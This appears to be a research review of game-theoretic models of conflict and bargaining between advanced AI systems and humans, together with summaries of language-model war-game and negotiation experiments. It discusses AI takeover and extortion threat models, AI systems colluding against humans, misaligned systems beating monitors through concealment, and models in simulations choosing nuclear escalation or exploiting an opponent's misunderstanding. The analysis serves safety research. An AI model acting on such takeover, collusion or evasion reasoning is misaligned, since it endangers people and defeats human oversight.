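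Uncertainty can turn this into a risk of war. Suppose a country must choose its leader before it knows whether the winner of a war would take 40 or 60 from the loser. A leader with a bias of 2 would get a payment of 5 in the first case and 10 in the second. A leader with a bias of 3 would get 10 in the first case but would demand too much in the second and start a war. With these numbers, the more aggressive leader is the better choice if the chance of the second case is below 20 percent. By choosing that leader, the country would knowingly accept some chance of war in return for better terms in the first case.

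Developers could probably set an AI negotiator's bias toward war more precisely than voters can choose a leader's. If the methods for inspecting code worked, developers could also prove that bias to a rival. This extrapolates from a model of human leaders, but it suggests that owners who dislike war could still have a reason to build systems that are more willing to fight than the owners themselves are.

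### A taste for risk

A taste for risk can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war, even if the decision-makers bear the whole cost of the war. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning the whole prize, and each values a share x of it at x². Half the prize is then worth 0.25 to each, while the whole prize is worth 1. If war costs each side c (in units of utility), fighting is worth 0.5 − c to each. When c is less than 0.25, both sides prefer fighting to an even split, and any other split gives one of them less than half, so no split is acceptable to both.

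A accepts a fixed share only if x² is at least 0.5 − c, and B accepts only if (1 − x)² is at least 0.5 − c. An even split comes closest to satisfying both, and it gives each side a value of 0.25. So no fixed split is better than war for both unless c is at least 0.25. With a cost of 0.1, each side would need about 63 percent of the prize.

Powell points out that both sides would still do better with the peaceful lottery described earlier than with war, if they could enforce the result. Risk-seeking is therefore much less dangerous in AI systems that can bind themselves to such a result than in systems that can't.

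An AI system could take gambles without liking risk, because its goal might need a large minimum of resources. Suppose A wants to run one calculation that takes 80 percent of the world's computing power, and anything less is useless to it. In the example where B will concede at most 70 percent, no division B would accept gives A enough, so A prefers to fight. The two sides might still avoid war by taking turns, with A using all the computers for part of the year.

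### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Diminishing returns to resources make an AI system less willing to fight. Suppose humans offer the system a tenth of the world's resources, and it would get everything if it won a war and nothing if it lost. Ignoring the cost of the war, if it values every unit of resources equally, it will fight whenever its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If a tenth of the resources would achieve 90 percent of what it wants, it will fight only if its chance of winning is above 90 percent.

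Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI system that might defeat humanity, but couldn't be confident of doing so, would compare what it could get by cooperating with what it would get from winning and from losing. If nobody could build reliably safe AI, humans might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands would take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible promises that left such systems with less to gain from winning.

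In the abstract of *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claims that very different goals all lead to risk aversion about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. This is a conjecture about systems that don't exist yet, and the exceptions could be important. For example, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible might value the last galaxy's worth of metal as much as the first.

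Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from that paperclip example. If such a system has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. It probably wouldn't believe the offer, and if humans did pay, it would be well placed to seize the rest. Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, and recommends this utility function as an ideal:

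u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra money loses value. If α is 0.01, the first $100 is worth about 0.63, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. A 50 percent chance of ruling the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5. A payment of $394 is worth about 0.98, so the system will slightly prefer to cooperate even if it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that humans will pay. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day paid indefinitely.

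The result holds even if the system is far less cautious. If α is 0.000001, the system is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, much as a large company might be. The payment needed to prevent a rebellion is then about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be less than the system's work is worth.

But no payment is enough if the system thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. A system that is too risk-averse may also misbehave in small ways. Forethought gives the example of a system that would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

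The arithmetic is sound for a system that has this utility function. Whether developers can produce such a system is a question for experiments, and one set of experiments found a side effect. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes models trained on twelve versions of a written constitution that was meant to make them risk-averse. The training also made the models favour near-term rewards more, and the paper cautions against relying on such training for safety until researchers understand the connection. This matters because a system that cares little about the future will also care little about losing future wages. (It would have less reason to start a preventive war, though.)

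### Spite

The argument from cost assumes that A doesn't care what happens to B. Suppose instead that A is spiteful, and subtracts s times whatever B gets from the value of its own share. A peaceful division is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A, while war is worth p − c_A − s(1 − p − c_B). Comparing the two shows that A prefers peace only if x is greater than

p − (c_A − s·c_B)/(1 + s).

So A bargains as though its cost of war were (c_A − s·c_B)/(1 + s). The damage to B partly makes up for the damage to A, and if war would hurt B much more than A, this cost can be negative. A would then rather fight than accept a share equal to its chance of winning. More destructive weapons might make such an agent more willing to fight.

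How much this endangers peace depends on whether both sides are spiteful. If only A is, the width of the bargaining range falls from c_A + c_B to (c_A + c_B)/(1 + s). However spiteful A is, some range remains as long as it still puts some value on its own share, because B can pay it enough to make up for the pleasure of hurting B. If both sides are equally spiteful, the width falls to

(c_A + c_B)(1 − s)/(1 + s),

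which is zero when s is 1, meaning that each side cares as much about its opponent's losses as about its own gains. With costs of 0.1 each and s at 0.5, the range is 0.13 wide if only one side is spiteful and 0.07 wide if both are, compared with 0.2 if neither is.

In the extreme case, which Clifton and colleagues call pure spite, an agent acts as though its only goal were to make another agent's outcome as bad as possible. No deal can satisfy both, since anything better for one is worse for the other.

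### Refusal to forgive

Clifton and colleagues also describe an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. An agent that chooses a commitment can include a fallback in case demands clash, but one that simply wants to keep punishing would see no reason to.

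Few human wars were clearly fought for goals beyond compromise, and people who claimed such goals often turned out to want things they could bargain over. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, distinguish revenge out of anger from retaliation meant to deter future attacks, and they consider wars driven by angry revenge rare. Their example is the Trojan War in the *Iliad*, and even there the heroes talk a great deal about ransoms, slaves and territory. They reach a similar conclusion about wars of religion. Crusaders divided the land they captured into small principalities and kept fighting one another in Europe, and the Thirty Years' War ended in a complicated settlement between Catholics and Protestants.

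Jackson and Morelli note that anger can also be useful, because a bargainer may get a better deal if others know that an unfair offer will make it angry enough to walk away. Spite has a similar advantage in the formula above. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1, raising s from 0 to 0.5 raises the least that A will accept from 0.5 to about 0.57.

### How training could produce spite

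Clifton and colleagues think pure spite and pure unforgivingness are unlikely on the face of it, because they are the extremes of a range. They take milder conflict-prone preferences more seriously, because these make the other causes of war more dangerous.

Training could favour spite if it selects agents by how they score relative to their opponents. Suppose two agents would each score 10 on a task, and developers keep whichever scores higher. If one agent gives up 1 point to lower the other's score by 3, it wins 9 to 7, even though both score lower than they would have otherwise. Over many rounds, this selection would favour agents that harm their rivals even when doing so lowers their own scores.

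The pressure toward spite is much weaker in a large group. If an agent competes with 99 others and developers compare its score with the others' average, giving up 1 point to make one rival lose 3 lowers that average by only 0.03. The spiteful agent falls behind by almost a full point. So the danger is greatest when developers train a few agents directly against each other.

Models in evolutionary biology have shown how spite and aggression towards outsiders can spread through a population. Drawing on this work, Clifton and colleagues say that similar pressures could appear in AI training, but they don't claim that anyone has observed them there. They also suggest that an AI system that learns from human behaviour could copy biases towards conflict that the humans would not endorse on reflection. Developers could look for and remove training environments that reward spite, and could test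 systems for behaviour that makes conflict more likely.

### Backups, copies and what an AI system can still lose

An AI system might expect to lose little in a war, even without any unusual preferences. It doesn't eat, so ruined farmland wouldn't harm it directly, and it could restore a destroyed copy of itself from a backup. These are reasonable inferences from AI systems being software, but how much they would matter in a war is conjecture.

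A backup saves an AI system's weights, and perhaps its memories, but not the chips and electricity it needs to run. A system that lost its data centres would have to replace them before it could do anything, which would require working chip factories and power stations. As long as people build and run those, a war that killed many people could seriously harm the system, even if it didn't care about them.

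How much a system loses from a delay depends on its patience. Suppose a war would stop a system from pursuing its goal for two years, after which it could carry on as before. Those two years are worth 19 percent of its whole future with an annual discount factor of 0.9, but only 2 percent with a factor of 0.99. A very patient system might therefore hardly mind losing its data centres if it were sure of getting others. But patience would make the loss seem larger if a rival used those two years to take permanent control of what the system wanted.

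If only the AI side has a low cost of war, there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A is an AI system with an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.01, and B is humanity with a cost of 0.3. A's share can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.8, which leaves plenty of room for a deal, though most of the range gives A more than half. The greater danger comes from hidden information. In the earlier example where A doesn't know B's cost, lowering A's cost from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of war from 37.5 percent to about 49 percent, because A has less to lose if B refuses its demand.

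Whether a copied system is willing to risk destruction also depends on how much each copy cares about what the others get. Forethought considers two extremes. If copies care as much about resources that go to other copies as about their own, humans could secure the cooperation of all of them by paying just one. But each copy might also readily sacrifice itself, since the others would carry on with the same goal. If each copy cares only about what it gets itself, a copy facing destruction gains nothing from having a backup, and humans would have to pay every copy separately. Forethought recommends paying every copy because this works in either case.

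Copies that care only about themselves would have more to fear from fighting, but they could also have an agency problem. A copy that gave orders from a well-protected data centre while others fought would be in much the same position as a human leader who keeps the gains of a war and leaves the losses to everyone else.

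## When one side is much stronger

A side that is almost certain to win a war usually has little to lose by fighting. Suppose A has a 99 percent chance of winning, and the losses from fighting equal 0.5 percent of the prize's value for A and 1 percent for B. War is then worth 98.5 percent of the prize to A and nothing to B. Both sides prefer any division that gives A between 98.5 and 100 percent to war, so B can secure at most 1.5 percent of the prize.

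In general, B can get at most 1 − p + c_A, which is B's chance of winning plus the damage it can do to A. B's own losses from war make it willing to accept less but don't raise this limit.

The argument from cost still predicts peace here, but that peace may amount to surrender. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with misaligned AI systems, gives the example of a system that estimates it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. It could offer to leave humans 80 percent of the reachable universe. If its developers then revealed defences that cut its chance to 5 percent, the humans' share would rise to 95 percent. A system with a 99.9 percent chance would offer humans only 0.1 percent. *Agenda* considers this much better than a fight humans would almost certainly lose, but also a sign that they had already failed catastrophically at alignment.

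A commenter on Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* extends this reasoning. As AI systems stand to lose less from war and humans have less to offer, the deal gets worse for humans, until all it offers them is a painless death if they don't resist. That could still be better for both sides than a violent war.

A tiny share can also be a good outcome if the prize is large enough. A thousandth of the reachable universe is far more than humans have now. To judge a peace settlement, people would need to compare it with what they had before AI, which the bargaining range doesn't show.

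### Why Goldstein stops at human-level power

Goldstein restricts his argument to AI roughly as powerful as humans because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. If one side is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, it has no reason to offer the other side anything. His conclusion that war is relatively likely therefore doesn't apply to AI systems far more powerful than humans, which might take over without a war.

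The restriction applies to the combined power of AI systems, so it can exclude systems that are individually no smarter than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that "merely human-level" AI could quickly rival human civilisation in population and resources. The two sides might then be evenly matched only briefly.

### What humans can withhold and what they can destroy

Mohseni, whose model also produced the earlier results on hidden capability and on halting AI development, compares the bargain with what each side would have without the other. For humans, this no-interaction baseline is the world before AI. Their disagreement point, or what they get if negotiation fails, can be lower because they might lose land, energy or lives. Mohseni calls the relationship a mutualism, a term from biology, only if both sides end up above their baselines.

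Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share h, and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−mh), where m is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (h = 1) at a productivity of 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive (m = 10), humans reach the same welfare with h = 0.1, so they could give up nine-tenths of all resources and be no worse off.

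The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. If humans get enough to keep their workers, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI produces κ(1 − h). Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that, where θ is its independence from humans. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans. If bargaining fails, it can take everything and produce κθ alone, minus whatever damage humans do. Let γ be that damage as a fraction of κ, the most the AI could ever produce. The AI prefers a deal only if

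κ(1 − h) > κθ − κγ,

which simplifies to

h < 1 − θ + γ.

So the share humans need must be below 1 − θ + γ. Here 1 − θ measures what humans can withhold, and γ measures what they can destroy. The table shows the most that the AI would leave to humans, who need 0.10:

| AI independence (θ) | Humans can't damage the AI (γ = 0) | Humans can destroy 8% of its output (γ = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
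| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.08 |

Exchange alone protects humans only while θ is below 0.9. If humans can also destroy 8 percent of the AI's output, they are protected until θ reaches 0.98. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), humans need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. Mohseni does not count a peace that rests only on this threat as a mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans didn't exist.

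Capability cancels out of the inequality, so an AI that becomes more capable has no extra reason to cut humans' share if it still needs them as much and has as much to fear from them. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are.

Mohseni assumes that growing capability will raise θ and lower γ. Whether γ falls depends on the kind of damage humans can do. If they can destroy 10 units of output, they threaten a tenth of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only a hundredth once it can produce 1,000. But if all the AI's data centres shared one power grid or one software flaw, humans could threaten the same fraction of its output however much it grew.

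Even when the AI could leave humans enough, it may not have to. Suppose it depends on humans completely, and a share of 0.05 would keep their workers and institutions going. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, and humans would fall to half their baseline welfare without a deal, it will give them just 0.05. Their welfare is then 0.39, well below the 0.63 they had before AI.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Without any alignment, some division would have left both sides above their baselines in 62 percent of the combinations, but bargaining produced such a division in only 37 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, as with the earlier figures on wasteful halts.

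The people who have leverage may also be a small minority. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can deal with whichever asks for the least, and competition pushes each group's share down to what it would get without a deal. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, can hold out for more.

In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when θ is 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the elite's advantages, they would also need no alignment when θ is 0.5.

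### How much alignment could replace leverage

Once the AI doesn't need humans and they can't harm it, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Leaving them the share they need costs the AI κh of its own output and gives humans a welfare of 0.63. With the usual weights of 1 − α on its own output and α on human welfare, the AI does better by sharing than by taking everything only if

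α > κh/(κh + 0.63).

With h at 0.1, the AI needs an alignment above 0.61 if its capability is 10, and above 0.94 if its capability is 100.

These values are minimums however the two sides bargain. An AI with all the bargaining power would choose the share it liked best, and it would need an alignment of about 0.73 and 0.96 respectively to leave humans enough. Any particular value of α depends on the units, so the important question is whether the required α keeps rising towards 1.

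It does so only under what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from that unit. The argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal supports only part of this premise, because an AI could keep wanting more resources without wanting them more and more strongly.

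With the original goal, about 42 percent of combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more. When Mohseni solved the model again with a goal whose value doesn't grow with capability, none did. The paper's strongest conclusion is therefore about AI systems with goals whose value grows with capability, and nobody knows whether future systems will have such goals.

### Whether humans could be safe without leverage

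Noah Smith argues that, because of comparative advantage, humans might keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $100 of research or $20 of bookkeeping, while an hour of human work can produce $1 of research or $10 of bookkeeping. An hour of human bookkeeping then frees half an hour of computing, which can produce $50 of research, so the computer's owner gains by hiring the person for anything less than $50.

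This works only while computing is scarce. If the owner could buy another half-hour of computing for $2, it would never pay the person more than $2. According to Mohseni, Smith recognises an exception of this kind: if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be advantageous.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the theory of comparative advantage assumes that both parties' labour continues to exist. It isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Europeans who reached the Americas also did not always gain more by trading with the people there than by taking their land.

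In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means that θ is below 1, because humans still add something to what the AI produces. But what they add, 1 − θ, must also exceed the share they need. This reply seems right, because comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading what they have, but it gives the stronger party no reason to let the weaker one keep what it has.

Barnett argues in the comments on his essay that as AI systems take over the economy, humans will become easier to harm, but AI systems will also have less reason to harm them because humans will have less power to get in the way. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely interfere with anyone's plans today, though they might if they controlled the world's major governments.

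Barnett recognises that AI systems might harm humans incidentally, as humans harm wild animals when they clear forests. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and may be able to enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also support norms that protect less capable agents, because more advanced systems will eventually surpass them too.

Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers and herders who wanted to use it, whether or not they saw the hunter-gatherers as a threat. This makes the comparison less reassuring. A norm of protecting less capable agents might help, but AI systems could agree to protect older AI systems and leave humans out.

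Barnett also replies that even extortion by AI systems would probably leave humans better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. In Mohseni's model, that wealth reduces the share humans need from 1 to 0.1, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to leave them that much.

AI systems might give up almost nothing by leaving humans alone, but that wouldn't give them a reason to do it. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce their energy by only that fraction. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't have a reason to pay just because he could easily afford it.

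If the AI's goals are insatiable, Mohseni's formula supports Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI with a capability of 100 expands into space and acquires a thousand times as many resources. If the new total counts as one unit, humans need only 0.0001 of it instead of 0.1, but it produces a thousand times as much for the AI. The AI still gives up 10 units of output (κh), so it still needs an alignment of about 0.94. For an AI with diminishing returns, however, the last ten-thousandth of its resources would be worth very little, and even slight concern for humans might be enough for it to leave them that share.

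Yudkowsky expects ambitious AI systems because companies profit from building them. If an AI withdrew to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and got the answer from it. This is evidence that o1 persists at a task, but it doesn't show that o1 seeks unlimited resources. Still, if many powerful systems exist, one that does seek unlimited resources might be enough to cause trouble.

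Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that humans should care more about sharing a law with AI systems than about sharing values with them. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to, where low prices and protection from theft matter much more than the residents' values. Humans might have few skills to sell to vastly more capable systems, but they could live comfortably on income from their property. In his view, sharing the law that AI systems use among themselves would protect humans.

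Secure property would also partly address another of Mohseni's concerns, that AI systems could harm humans without violence by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. A family that owns farmland gets richer when its price rises, but one that rents its home and lives on wages could lose both the home and the wages.

Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. Once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI system, in which case it matters whether that system cares about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

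This reply leaves out the possibility that an AI system might respect human property to protect its own. Suppose it would gain 0.015 by taking what humans own, but doing so would carry a 5 percent chance of destroying the law that protects its own holdings, which are worth 0.45. That risk would cause an average loss of 0.0225, which is more than the gain, so the system leaves human property alone. In the model, this loss would be part of γ, even though humans did nothing to cause it.

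The danger is that AI systems could deny humans the protection of the law without weakening the law among themselves. Similarly, in the nineteenth century, American courts protected settlers' property from other settlers while the government took land from Native Americans.

Some violations might also go undetected. The commenter on Barnett's essay imagines an AI system that would profit from a pandemic. It could release one secretly but couldn't openly offer to refrain in return for payment. Barnett replies that in the near future surviving humans would still be able to retaliate, which means they would have leverage.

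### Would AI systems restrain one another?

If one AI system became far stronger than all others, the fate of humans would depend on its goals alone. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful systems would be safer than one. Suppose one system in ten is aligned with human interests. A single dominant system would then have a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If many systems shared power, about a tenth of them would be aligned, and humans might also gain influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. They acknowledge that humans could instead become casualties of a long war between AI systems.

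The argument is strongest if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent. If all ten are copies of one model, that chance is only about 10 percent.

Whether more than one system survives may depend on timing. In a model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful system attacks its rivals as soon as it can. Suppose it needs 30 days to prepare. A rival 15 days behind that needs 3 days to prepare a defence will be ready after 18 days and survive, but a rival 60 days behind will not. The model leaves out bargaining, so it shows when the leader could eliminate its rivals but not whether it would prefer a deal with them.

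Several AI systems might compete for human help, but Mohseni finds that this competition can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ. If θ is 0.95, humans will be offered no more than 0.05, however many systems bid. Copies of one model, or systems that one developer runs, may not bid against each other at all.

The systems might also make peace among themselves at human expense. Suppose two AI systems each hold 45 percent of all resources and 49.5 percent of military strength, while humans hold 10 percent of resources and 1 percent of military strength. Suppose also that a side's chance of winning equals its share of military strength. A war against one of the AI systems would cost its attackers 0.1 between them, but a war against humans would cost the two AI systems only 0.005 between them.

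If one AI system joined with humans to attack the other, the war would be worth 0.505 − 0.1 = 0.405 to the attackers, less than the 0.55 they already hold. If the two AI systems joined forces against humans, the war would be worth 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985 to them, more than the 0.9 they already hold. Humans would have to give up all but 1.5 percent of the resources to make peace attractive to both systems, the same as if they faced a single AI system.

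The commenter on Barnett's essay expects AI systems to be good enough at coordinating to make such a deal. Goldstein describes how they might learn to act together, first through strikes at companies that use AI workers and then through shared research funds, taxes and police forces. If AI systems could also bind themselves by reading each other's code, they might reach agreements that humans couldn't easily join. The abilities that help AI systems avoid war with each other could therefore make humans less safe.

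A weaker AI system might have a reason to protect humans. Suppose one system has 52 percent of the military strength, another has 40 percent and humans have 8 percent. If the two systems split the humans' strength equally, the weaker one would have a 44 percent chance of winning a later war against the stronger. With humans as allies, its chance would be 48 percent. Humans would need enough strength to be useful, though. If the shares were 52, 47 and 1 percent, the alliance would raise the weaker system's chance by only half a percentage point.

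Too little coordination could also be dangerous. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers AI systems competing in a massive industrial race without being able to coordinate. In such a race, humans might die if keeping them alive required a substantial fraction of any one system's resources.

Systems that care about humans might each wait for another system to help. In Mohseni's model, all of them benefit when humans do well, whichever system helps, so a system gives something only if every system that cares more about humans has already given all it has.

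AI systems that leave resources for humans might also lose ground to systems that don't. Suppose systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned systems leave humans 10 percent of theirs while misaligned systems leave nothing. If monitors catch 30 percent of misaligned systems and take half the resources of each one caught, misaligned systems lose an average of 15 percent, which is more than aligned systems give up, and they gradually disappear. If better concealment cuts the detection rate to 15 percent, they lose only 7.5 percent and eventually displace the aligned systems.

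If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems that they monitor, detection falls as misaligned systems spread. With a detection rate that starts at 30 percent, misaligned systems then take over once they make up more than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside that population. Developers can also retire misaligned systems, but only while they can recognise them and still control which systems get copied.

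## How current AI models behave in conflicts and negotiations

Researchers can put today's language models in charge of imaginary countries and companies and count how often they avoid a costly fight, though nobody can yet observe how AI systems as powerful as humanity would bargain. The argument that AI systems would keep the peace because war is costly applies only when both sides would be worse off fighting. To test it, an experiment has to tell the models what peace and war are worth, and the best-known experiments have not done this.

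### The first war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, all now several generations old. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. They could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. The researchers ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

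All the models built up their military strength in every scenario, and none became significantly less aggressive over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action. In the scenario with no initial incident, 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's nearly 600 actions per simulation were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, averaged about 20.

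In one simulation, GPT-3.5 played a nation called Red and launched a full nuclear attack to remove the new nuclear capability of another nation, Purple, which it described as a threat to Red's security. This reasoning resembles the logic of preventive war.

These simulations can't show whether the nations would have done better by keeping the peace, because the models had no score to maximise. Their actions changed figures such as economic output and political stability, but the models had to decide how much each one mattered. Rivera and colleagues also gave some nations the aim of changing the world order, and they accept that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

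### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and gave them a way to win. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides announced what they would do and then chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

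At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that one of the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most conciliatory choice they made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time.

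The rules gave little reward for peaceful choices. Whichever side escalated further gained ground, and gaining enough ground won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but this did not count against the winner. If both sides had returned to their starting positions, neither would have gained anything. Apart from the risk of destroying each other, one side's gain was always the other's loss, so no deal would have been better for both than fighting. The results show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards escalation, but not that they would turn down a settlement that was better for both sides.

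GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, and its typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. However, the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and in another, that whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything. Payne recognises that the games can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

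Payne also included two scenarios in which one state was rising and the other declining. In all of these games, the models reasoned about windows of opportunity and the need to act before the balance shifted. But in one game, Claude cited a line in the scenario text stating that the opportunity might not come again. Under the rules Payne describes, forces changed only through combat, so the "rising" state did not grow stronger over time. These games therefore test how models respond to a description of a power shift rather than a real one.

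When an accident happened, only the side that had it knew the action was unintended, which gave that side private information. Claude and Gemini sometimes planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead of clearing it up. At low levels of escalation, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than announced. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its record in minor disputes would have underestimated how far it would go in serious ones.

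### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round, the players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. This is the same ranking as in the Prisoner's Dilemma about arming.

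Four models played 20 games each under four conditions, for a total of 320 games. In the basic version, two players didn't know how long the game would last. The other versions added a third player, told two players that there would be exactly ten periods, or let two players send each other messages that bound neither of them. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. (The figures for individual models follow from the averages and changes that Chupilkin reports.)

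| Model | Basic version | Third player | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

Chupilkin attributes the wars in games with a known end to backward induction. Both sides will attack in the last period, so each has a reason to attack in the period before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning holds for the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game an attack also ends play, so a side that attacks early gives up everything it could have earned later.

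Suppose that in each period a player gets 4 for attacking alone, 3 for peace, 2 for mutual attack and 0 for being attacked, and that payoffs are summed across periods. Two players who keep the peace for nine periods and attack each other in the tenth get 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 each. A player who attacks in the first period gets at most 4 in total, and one who waits until the ninth to attack gets at most 28. Peace until the last period is therefore an equilibrium, but 60 of the 80 wars in these games began in the first period.

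The prompt Chupilkin published ranks the results but doesn't specify whether payoffs accumulate. If only the final result counts, attacking at once makes sense. This omission is the experiment's main weakness, because nobody can tell which wars were mistakes. The models may also have been repeating a textbook conclusion about a different game.

The messages helped even though they were only talk. This is consistent with Fearon's result, which applies when each side gains by appearing tougher than it is, whereas here both sides might gain by agreeing to wait. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. However, of the 34 wars that began despite messages, 27 started with an attack on an opponent that was doing nothing, compared with 25 of 52 in the basic version.

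### Bargaining when failure costs both sides

Bargaining experiments come closer to testing the argument from cost, because they specify what each side gets without a deal. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model played three representatives, each trying to get the most for its own group. One requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group got a fallback payoff. Two of the four possible plans were better for all three groups than the fallback.

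In 60 games, the proposer chose one of those two plans only six times, although random choice would have picked one about 30 times. The proposer had seen everyone's payoffs and a reminder that it needed three votes, so its choices don't reflect the risk-return trade-off, in which a side gambles because it doesn't know what its opponent will accept. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, successful deals rose to 31.

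Across both versions, the voters accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83. So the failures came from poor offers, and a small aid to reasoning prevented many of them. The experiment used only one model, and proposers couldn't learn from a refusal because they could make only one offer.

An earlier study that Ali describes used GPT-4.1 to compare voting rules. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. When every group had a veto, only two passed, and both helped everyone. Without a veto, two parties could make a deal that harmed the third, and two strong AI systems might do the same to humans.

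*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts, with private information on at least one side. One version ran 540 negotiations of up to ten rounds, in which both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree. Unlike the main version, it left out every mention of patience and time pressure. The study reports that negotiations were highly efficient but delayed. Comparing the two versions is a rare test of what happens when disagreement carries a smaller penalty, but only the penalty for waiting changes, and neither side can attack the other.

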